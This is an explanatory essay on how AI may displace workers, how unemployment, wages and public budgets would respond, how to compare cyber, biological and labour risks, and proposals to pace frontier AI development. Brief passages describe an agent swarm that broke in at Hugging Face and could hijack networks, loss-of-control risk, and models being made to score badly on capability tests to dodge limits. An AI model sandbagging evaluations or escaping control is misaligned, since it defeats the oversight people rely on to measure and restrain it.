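US employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributes the fall in unemployment to a smaller workforce, as more people retire and the government restricts immigration. New claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Mass layoffs would raise those claims within weeks, so the low level is strong evidence that none were under way.

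Announced job cuts look more alarming. American employers announced 75,321 in November, 71 percent more than in October, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report, adds that employers cited AI for 28 percent of the November cuts and for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of the year.

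That is about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. These cuts are also only planned, and a company may attribute them to AI because it would rather not tell investors that its sales are weak. Total announced cuts for the year so far were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025.

Slow hiring is harder to see because nobody announces it. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring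 boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends on the earlier trend, which might have slowed anyway.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that a rise of one standard deviation in its measure of exposure to AI agents was associated with 4.8 percent fewer job postings over six months. The older rankings of which occupations are exposed to AI did not consistently predict where postings fell. If that result holds up, studies that rely on those rankings could miss part of the effect of newer systems.

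### More code, slightly more software

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, with both figures based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. But a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts or only drafts emails with a chatbot, so the share is a poor measure of how many jobs are at risk.

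Freelance work can change faster, because clients can stop ordering it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and their work shows that AI can increase activity on one task much more than it increases finished output. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

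A firm that wanted to produce the same amount as before could manage with 64 percent fewer programmers if it measured output by code alone, because each programmer would now produce 2.8 times as much. If it measured output by releases, it could manage with 23 percent fewer. It might keep all its programmers if cheaper software led customers to order more.

The gap between code written and software released fits the view that reorganising work takes far longer than improving a model. But the gap could close quickly if AI became good at testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, because these firms already use it for coding.

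### Why the speed of displacement matters

People lose jobs and find new ones all the time, so unemployment depends on the rates at which both happen. Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs in a month, f the share of unemployed people who find work in a month, and u the unemployment rate. Unemployment stops changing when the number of people losing jobs equals the number finding them, which means that s(1 − u) = fu, or

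u = s ÷ (s + f)

The table uses invented but realistic numbers to illustrate a case in which AI displaces a tenth of all jobs, on top of ordinary job losses.

| Case | s | f | Unemployment moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1.00% | 25% | 3.8% |
| A tenth of jobs displaced over ten years | 1.08% | 25% | 4.2% |
| A tenth displaced over one year | 1.83% | 25% | 6.8% |
| A tenth displaced over one year, and finding work becomes half as likely | 1.83% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
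| Displacement over, but finding work still half as likely | 1.00% | 12.5% | 7.4% |

AI displaces the same number of jobs in every case except the first. If the displacement took ten years, its effect on unemployment would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation. If it took one year, unemployment would rise by about three percentage points, or roughly five million Americans.

The worst outcomes come from a fall in f, the rate at which unemployed people find work. Displaced workers compete for the same vacancies, and employers post fewer when they are losing customers or waiting to see what AI can do. In the recession of 2008 and 2009, f fell by roughly two fifths in the United States. If it fell by half, unemployment would reach about 11 percent within a year of the start of displacement, higher than the 10 percent peak of that recession, and would stay high after the displacement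 ended.

Some evidence suggests that f is already lower for people whose jobs AI can do. Goldman Sachs found that Americans who lost such jobs from 2025 onwards searched for about a month longer than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. The bank had to guess whose job AI had taken, because the survey it used doesn't record this. With f at 25 percent, an average search takes four months. If everyone's search took five months, f would be 20 percent and unemployment would settle at 4.8 percent instead of 3.8 percent.

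Unemployment can also stay low when employers have largely stopped hiring. If s falls to 0.8 percent and f to 20 percent, the formula still gives 3.8 percent. Fewer people lose their jobs, but those without one take longer to find work. This resembles the United States in 2026, where layoffs are rare and young people struggle to find jobs.

The formula leaves out people who give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. It also treats all workers and all places alike. Both simplifications make it underestimate the harm from sudden job losses, as the history of trade with China shows.

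### What happened to workers after the China shock

American imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, and many factories couldn't compete. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that this competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In a 2016 study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

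Nationally, this came to at most 200,000 jobs a year, far fewer than American employers cut in an ordinary month. Standard economic theory suggested that people would move to other industries or towns.

Many did not. The losses were concentrated in places that depended on a few industries, such as furniture-making towns in the South. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition from China stopped increasing around 2010, but employment and incomes in the affected places were still lower in 2019 than they would have been without it. Other local employers replaced only about 14 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39.

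*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by the same economists and two colleagues, found that the number of jobs in the affected places more than recovered after 2010. But most of the growth came from young people and immigrants who took their first American jobs in health care, education, shops and hospitality. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs, and on the whole they never regained their lost earnings.

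Displacement by AI might be easier to recover from in some ways than the China shock, which did the most lasting harm in specialised places with few graduates. Many of the office jobs exposed to AI are in large cities with varied employers. But Chinese imports did not affect most office jobs, whereas Amodei argues that AI might also take the jobs that displaced workers would turn to.

AI could also displace many more workers than the China shock did, and much faster. A tenth of American jobs is about 16 million, and losing them in one year would be at least 80 times the China shock's annual losses. The evidence from trade can't show how an economy would respond to losses on that scale, but it gives little reason to assume that displaced workers would find comparable work without help.

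### When automation outruns investment

Even people who keep their jobs could earn less. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe the economy as a range of tasks from simple to complex. Machines can do the simpler ones, and people do the rest. As AI improves, machines can do more complex tasks, and people crowd into those that remain.

Investment raises wages because more machines produce more of what machines can make, which makes the work that only people can do scarcer and more valuable. Automation without enough new machines lowers wages, because more people compete to do fewer tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

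A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the number of machines per worker, where one machine does as much as one person. If customers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, the wage is

w = (K(1 − a) ÷ a)^a

where 1 is the wage in an economy with no machines at all. The numbers below are invented.

| Share of tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
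|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 31.5 | 6.3 |

Going from 50 to 80 percent automation with the same machines raises output by about two thirds but cuts wages by about a third. The extra income goes to the owners of the machines. If investment quadruples the number of machines in the same period, wages double instead.

In this model, a software feedback loop is close to the worst case for wages, because better software could make far more tasks automatable within months, while data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build. A slow takeoff gives investment time to catch up with automation.

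Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If machines can do everything, wages collapse, because nobody would pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same work. Even then, wages might still grow if AI also makes the whole economy more productive by speeding up research.

The model assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so it leaves out the unemployment that a rapid change would probably cause. It also treats workers as interchangeable, when in practice a few specialists might become very well paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found little difference in pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations.

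### From lost wages to banks and budgets

People who lose their jobs spend less. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, who studied American bank accounts, found that household spending dropped by about 6 percent when someone became unemployed and by roughly another 12 percent when unemployment benefits ran out. Businesses that lose these customers may then lay off their own staff, who never competed with AI. The effect could be larger if AI displaced well-paid office workers, because they spend more than the average worker.

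Mortgages would spread displaced workers' losses to banks. A homeowner who loses her income can usually sell the house and repay the loan, so a bank loses most when house prices have also fallen. Sudden displacement in one city would force many people to sell at once, lowering the prices they were relying on to repay their loans, whereas gradual displacement gives people time to sell.

Governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If the government collected 25 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits (rates invented for illustration), a shift of a trillion dollars a year from wages to profits would reduce its revenue by $100 billion a year. Any extra benefits would add to the shortfall. Faster growth could make up for this, but only if the gains arrived soon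 enough and the government could tax them.

The IMF staff paper *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024) advises against a special tax on AI, because it could slow productivity growth, and recommends stronger taxes on income from capital and better unemployment insurance. Companies can move their profits abroad more easily than most workers can move themselves, so a government that waited until its revenue from wage taxes had collapsed might find profits hard to tax.

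Share prices would give little warning of job losses, because the shares of companies that replaced staff profitably could rise while employment fell. Those shares would fall later if too many customers had lost their incomes. Shares in firms whose services AI had made worthless would fall straight away.

The economy could also suffer if AI disappoints. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that companies might spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years, by some industry estimates, and raise about half of it from outside investors, mostly as debt. Those investors expect large future profits. If AI improves more slowly than they expect, or if firms are slow to start paying for it, some borrowers could default and share prices could fall sharply.

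Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second most senior official, estimated in 2025 that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households about $20 trillion. Much of that loss would fall on wealthier people, who own most of the shares, but their spending supports other people's jobs. The Straits Times reports that investment in AI is also now helping to limit job cuts in the United States. A sudden halt to that investment would remove this support.

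A central bank would find it hard to prepare for both dangers. Lower interest rates would help after a crash or a collapse in spending, but they can't make a displaced accountant's skills valuable again. In early December 2026, investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

A crash caused by disappointment with AI could speed up the replacement of workers by AI that already exists. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the decline in routine American jobs since the 1980s happened in or around recessions, when firms that had to cut costs replaced people for good.

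### How quickly governments could pay people

Replacing lost wages mostly takes money, which governments can distribute much faster than vaccines. How long it takes depends on whether they already have a list of the people to pay and a way to send them the money.

| Measure | Precedent | Time to first payments or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cash payments | United States, 2020 | About two weeks after the law passed, for people whose bank details the tax authority had |
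| Unemployment insurance | United States | Two to three weeks after a claim in normal times, but months for some people in 2020 |
| Subsidies to keep staff on the payroll | United Kingdom, 2020 | About five weeks after the announcement |
| Public jobs | US Civil Works Administration, 1933–34 | More than four million people at work in about ten weeks |
| Payments from a public wealth fund | Alaska | Six years between the fund's creation and its first dividend |

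Unemployment insurance would be the first support most displaced workers get, but in most US states it lasts no more than 26 weeks and replaces only part of a person's pay. It also requires a previous job, so graduates who can't find work usually get nothing, even though the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for young people trying to enter the labour market.

Subsidies that keep staff on the payroll worked well in the pandemic because customers were going to come back. They are poorly suited to displacement by AI, because an employer that no longer needs a worker will let her go when the subsidy ends. Wage insurance encourages displaced workers to accept a lower-paid job quickly, but it pays nothing until they find one.

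A basic income would reach everyone, including people who have never worked. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. A public wealth fund could pay for this out of its returns, but at 4 percent a year it would need about $81 trillion, roughly the value of all listed American companies. Building it would take decades unless AI companies gave the public a large share of their stock before its value rose.

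Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to spend the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The Civil Works Administration hired millions of people in a few months, but much of its work was building roads and repairing schools. Care workers and teachers need training and vetting before they can work with patients and children. Sperling's approach therefore suits displacement that takes years. If it happened suddenly, governments would need to provide cash first.

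Legislatures could save time by deciding on payments in advance. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed sending people money automatically when the average unemployment rate over three months rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In the illustration above, payments would begin in the second month if AI displaced a tenth of jobs in one year, but would never begin if the same displacement took ten years, because unemployment wouldn't rise far enough to trigger them.

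Such a trigger would also miss a freeze in hiring. American unemployment fell by half a percentage point in the year to November 2026, so young people who couldn't find a first job would have received nothing under Sahm's rule. A second trigger could depend on the share of people in their early twenties who have work. Legislators could adopt it without settling whether AI or remote work caused the hiring freeze, because young people without an income need the money either way.

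## How to weigh a rare catastrophe against a likely disruption

Money a government spends on displaced workers can't also go to vaccine prototypes or repairs to open-source software. The government therefore has to compare a catastrophe that probably won't happen in any given year with a disruption that may already have begun. Any method for doing this relies on assumptions, but a useful one makes them explicit, so that anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how it affects the ranking.

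### Six questions

It helps to ask the same six questions about each danger. How likely is it? How bad are a typical case and the worst case? Can people undo the damage? How much warning would they get? Would a faster takeoff make it worse? How much would preparation help? The answers below reflect the evidence at the end of 2026.

| | Cyber attack | Biological misuse | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
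| Probability | Attacks happen now; one that cripples a whole economy is much less likely | Median forecasts of 0.2% to 1.5% a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Hiring of young people is already weak; mass unemployment is uncertain |
| Typical case | Days or weeks of disruption | A failed attempt that kills nobody | Months without pay, then often a worse job |
| Worst case | Trillions of dollars lost, or a part in starting a war | Many millions dead | Most people lose their income and bargaining power for good |
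| Reversibility | Engineers can usually restore systems | Nobody can undo deaths | Governments can replace income quickly, but careers may never recover |
| Warning time | 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up, but only hours for some flaws | Possibly none before people fall ill | Weeks for layoffs, longer for a hiring freeze |
| Effect of a faster takeoff | Large if repairs fall behind | Moderate at first, because laboratory work slows attackers too | Large, because unemployment depends on how fast jobs disappear |
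| Effect of preparation | Large, mostly through well-known measures | Large if it is in place before an outbreak | Large for income, smaller for careers |

A danger's probability and size determine how much it matters, but when to prepare depends on how much warning there will be. A government can design cash payments now and send them only if unemployment rises, but it has to install air samplers before an epidemic starts if they are to detect it. Even people who think a biological attack is unlikely should therefore support some early spending on defenses against one.

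The best use of the next dollar depends on how much preparation would reduce each danger. A huge danger that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one that a cheap measure would halve. For example, biosecurity experts thought that safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if AI helped many non-experts. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the safeguards would save 850 expected lives a year. A programme that cost $5 billion a year would then spend about $6 million per life saved, or about $59,000 if the epidemic would kill 10 million.

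### A comparison in deaths and dollars

The experts' median forecast for a human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. The difference is 1.2 percentage points. If the epidemic kills 100,000 people, AI adds

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

expected deaths a year. If it kills 10 million, AI adds 120,000. Ten million is not an extreme figure, since the World Health Organization estimated that Covid caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. The forecasters' question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so 1,200 is the lowest number their answers allow.

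To put cyber losses and unemployment on the same scale, the next table values a life at $10 million, a little less than US government agencies do. The other assumptions are:

- AI raises the yearly cost of cyber crime, which Anthropic puts at $500 billion, by a tenth.
- AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of the $3.5 trillion attack on a payments system that Lloyd's modelled.
- There is a 25 percent chance in a given year that AI raises US unemployment by three percentage points for a year. Five million people each lose $60,000 in pay.

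The tenth, the one point, the 25 percent and the $60,000 are invented.

| Danger | Chance that AI adds in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic that kills 100,000 | 1.2% | $1 trillion | $12 billion | 1,200 |
| Epidemic that kills 10 million | 1.2% | $100 trillion | $1,200 billion | 120,000 |
| More cyber crime | certain | $50 billion | $50 billion | 5,000 |
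| Attack on a payments system | 1% | $3.5 trillion | $35 billion | 3,500 |
| Higher US unemployment | 25% | $300 billion | $75 billion | 7,500 |

The ranking depends on the assumed size of the epidemic. Biological misuse comes last if the epidemic is the smaller one, behind unemployment at $75 billion and the two kinds of cyber loss at $85 billion together, but first by a factor of 14 if it is the larger one. The order changes at about 700,000 deaths.

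For someone who expects an epidemic to kill 10 million people, the other assumptions matter much less. Biology would still rank first if AI added only a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk, or if a life were valued at $1 million. Forecasters who knew the result of the laboratory trial with novices expected a smaller rise than the one assumed here, from 0.2 to 0.7 percent, even if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. At that rise, biology ranks first only if an epidemic kills more than about 1.7 million people.

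The unemployment figure covers one country for one year, and the expected cost rises the longer job losses last. If the same shock hit the whole world economy, which is about four times as large, and lasted four years, its expected cost would be $1.2 trillion, the same as the larger epidemic's.

But lost wages differ somewhat from a death or a stolen bank balance, because if AI does the work instead, the economy still gets the output, and much of the $300 billion goes to the employers' owners and customers. Someone who cares only about total output could put the cost close to zero, while someone who thinks a dollar matters more to a laid-off worker than to a shareholder would count most of it.

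### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Expected values depend heavily on the rarest cases, for which we have the least evidence. Suppose that of every hundred such epidemics, ninety would kill 100,000 people, nine would kill 10 million and one would kill a billion. The average is about 11 million deaths, and the worst epidemic accounts for 91 percent of it. If the worst case were one in a thousand instead, the average would fall to about 2 million. We can't determine from data whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because no epidemic on record has killed a billion people.

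This kind of comparison can therefore give a precise answer that rests on a guess. A careful response is to try several guesses and favour measures that look worthwhile under most of them. DNA screening meets this test well because it is cheap and also helps against accidental orders. Some people instead ignore very small probabilities, a less careful response that means spending nothing on dangers that could kill the most people.

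A second difficulty is deciding whether to measure money and lives on one scale. Governments derive the value of a life from how much money people accept to take small risks. If workers take an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million a year and one is expected to die, so a life is valued at $10 million. This method is reasonable for deciding whether a road needs a crash barrier, but it is little help in judging how bad it would be to lose a tenth of a country's people. People in poorer countries also accept less money for the same risk, so applying the method strictly would value their lives at less, which many people find unacceptable.

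The comparison could also be limited to deaths. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that experienced male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 percent more likely than expected to die in the year after a mass layoff. People of working age in the United States normally have about a 0.4 percent chance of dying in a year. If that chance rose by half for all five million newly unemployed people, 10,000 more would die. A 25 percent chance of this gives 2,500 expected deaths, twice as many as from the smaller epidemic. However, Christopher Ruhm found that total US deaths tend to fall in recessions, partly because fewer people die on the roads, so it is uncertain whether deaths across the whole population would rise or fall.

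The risks also affect each other, which rating them separately would miss. US state and local health departments cut tens of thousands of jobs after the 2008 recession, so mass unemployment could leave a country less able to spot an outbreak. The 2017 WannaCry cyber attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. If it had happened in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, many more patients would probably have died.

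An invented example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5 percent, that there is a 30 percent chance of a major attack on hospitals while it lasts, and that the attack raises 10 million deaths by 5 percent. This adds

0.015 × 0.3 × 500,000 = 2,250

expected deaths a year, or $22.5 billion. Someone who had counted only the $85 billion of direct cyber losses would have understated the case for securing hospitals by about a fifth.

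### What a delay would buy

Slower AI development would give defenders time, and the value of that time differs greatly between the three risks. A delay shortens the exposure window only if defenders start work before the capability appears. If they wait until then, they face the same window later.

During a year-long pause, software maintainers could fix about 1,200 of the 4,458 security flaws that remained in Anthropic's November count, if they kept up their recent pace and nobody reported more. But attackers can already use today's models, and open-weight developers would continue to catch up while the leading companies waited. A pause by those companies alone could therefore shorten the period in which defenders have better models than attackers.

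A year would be more useful in biology, where the best defences take time and AI can't speed them up. The American rule on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027, ten months after December 2026. Companies could test prototype vaccines and cities could install air samplers. Noahpinion also suggests better security around biological laboratories. On the figures above, each year at the lower level of risk would avoid 1,200 or 120,000 expected deaths. But if nobody used the time to prepare, the higher risk would only be delayed by a year.

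Workers would gain more from a slower pace than from a later start. If AI displaced a tenth of jobs in one year, unemployment would approach 6.8 percent whether that year was 2028 or 2029. If the same losses took two years, it would approach 5.4 percent. A pause followed by a rapid advance would do little for workers, except give legislatures time to set up payments.

### Proposals to pace AI development

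In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately across all the leading companies, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow progress later. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

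There is reason to think that governments can already slow individual companies. Fortune reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected particular models that the companies had already built, but did not change how fast the companies used AI to build the next ones.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees asked a government instead of their own managers. A laboratory that slows down alone loses out to its rivals. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory then scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

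This changes if the companies believe their own warnings. If racing alone is dangerous enough to score only 2, each company does best to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same. OpenAI's Pachocki seems to think this way. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If the companies do see it this way, they need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments.

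That September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

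In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he believed that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face also worried him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument for delay is therefore mostly about loss of control, and he would spend the time on alignment, which does little for workers displaced by AI.

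Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which they call a "speed limit on capabilities growth" in a summary of their article. They also suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular AI research in data centres and to verify that companies comply. Ord lists similar options, including monthly limits and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels.

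Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a good way to measure it, and none exists. A government could, for example, cap the yearly rise in Epoch's index at 14 points, roughly the recent rate. But a model could become far better at hacking while its average score hardly changed, and a company near the limit would have an incentive to make its model score badly on the test. Limits on specific dangerous abilities would solve the first problem, but companies would still have an incentive to make their models score badly.

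Amodei later proposed a limit that is easier to measure. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to test the new model.

Ord's result on generation times suggests that a fixed minimum wait between rounds of improvement would rule out growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six rounds a year, but it doesn't limit the gain from each round, so progress could still be very fast. A waiting period therefore works best together with a limit on how capable each new model may be.

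The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the July letter and found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. It thought the claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response, depended more on qualitative arguments. It therefore proposes a conditional slowdown, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety and resilience work or to putting existing AI to use.

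IFP would apply five tests to any such policy. It should:

- target only serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap or useful even if the risks turn out to be small;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen can still agree on a conditional policy, because a sceptic expects that no company will ever cross the threshold. IFP does not argue that automation already justifies such measures. The approach's main weakness for the three risks is that moving resources towards deployment would displace workers sooner, even if the policy made biological and cyber attacks less likely. Under the test about irreversible harms, the government has little reason to object to those job losses.

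### The case against slowing down

The most serious harm from delay is lost lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying the treatments by a year would lead to 6 million deaths. That is 50 times the 120,000 deaths expected each year from the larger epidemic. Delay could also reduce economic growth, and one percent of world output is more than $1 trillion, close to the dollar value of those 120,000 deaths.

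These figures suggest that biological misuse alone can't justify a general slowdown if the slowdown delays medicine by the same amount. The risk of losing control of AI could justify one, because with about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million expected lives. The case for a slowdown may therefore depend less on the three risks compared here than on whether the extra time would make extinction even slightly less likely.

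However, a year's slowdown in AI research would probably not delay cures by a year. Trials and manufacturing already take up most of the time needed to get a cure to patients, and biologists could go on using existing models. If the slowdown delayed treatments by only a week, about 115,000 more people would die, roughly as many as in the larger epidemic. IFP's proposal could even bring some treatments forward by moving chips from AI research to medical research.

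Rival countries are a harder problem. Axios quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't". Amodei accepts much of this argument. He rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection weaker than Amodei believes.

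The length of the delay matters. On AISI's cyber tests, the strongest open-weight model, from a Chinese company, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. If China's best systems are no closer than that, American companies could wait six weeks and keep most of their lead. They would lose it if they waited the year or two that Amodei describes, unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap.

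Defenders also need better AI. Today's models find flaws faster than people can fix them, so a model that could write and test reliable repairs would help a lot. Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work such as this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will let its staff use a new model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has judged the model safe for internal use. The exemption could become a loophole, because a tool that finds bugs in AI software also makes the next model easier to build.

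Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse poorly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favoured. This would be harder for a regulator with clear public thresholds than for one that judged each case privately, but the thresholds themselves could favour an established company.

Some critics doubt that there is anything to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he sees no real cause for concern, because AI that writes more code may just be a useful tool. The article also reports suspicions that such warnings are a business strategy. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to have outside evaluators check its warnings, though they don't settle whether the warnings are true.

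### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess risks when they began to train or use a leading model internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and evaluators would work inside every leading company. The law would also impose the waiting period and include a power to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety measures. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no values for those thresholds, so nobody can yet say which models the law would have stopped.

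Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is trying a 14-day waiting period. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. If a training cycle takes three months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 15 percent, while the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would lengthen it by 67 to 100 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

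Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its share price rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, though they might react differently to a year-long one.

Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. thezvi says the companies have not given them the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports would restrain a company that treated them as paperwork. Axios also reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

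The companies have continued to release stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to moderate the pace of their work but not stop it.

Governments have shown more interest in sharing information than in slowing down. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected his call for a slowdown in September, and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours and to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic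 risks from models they use internally. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model. The company says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready.
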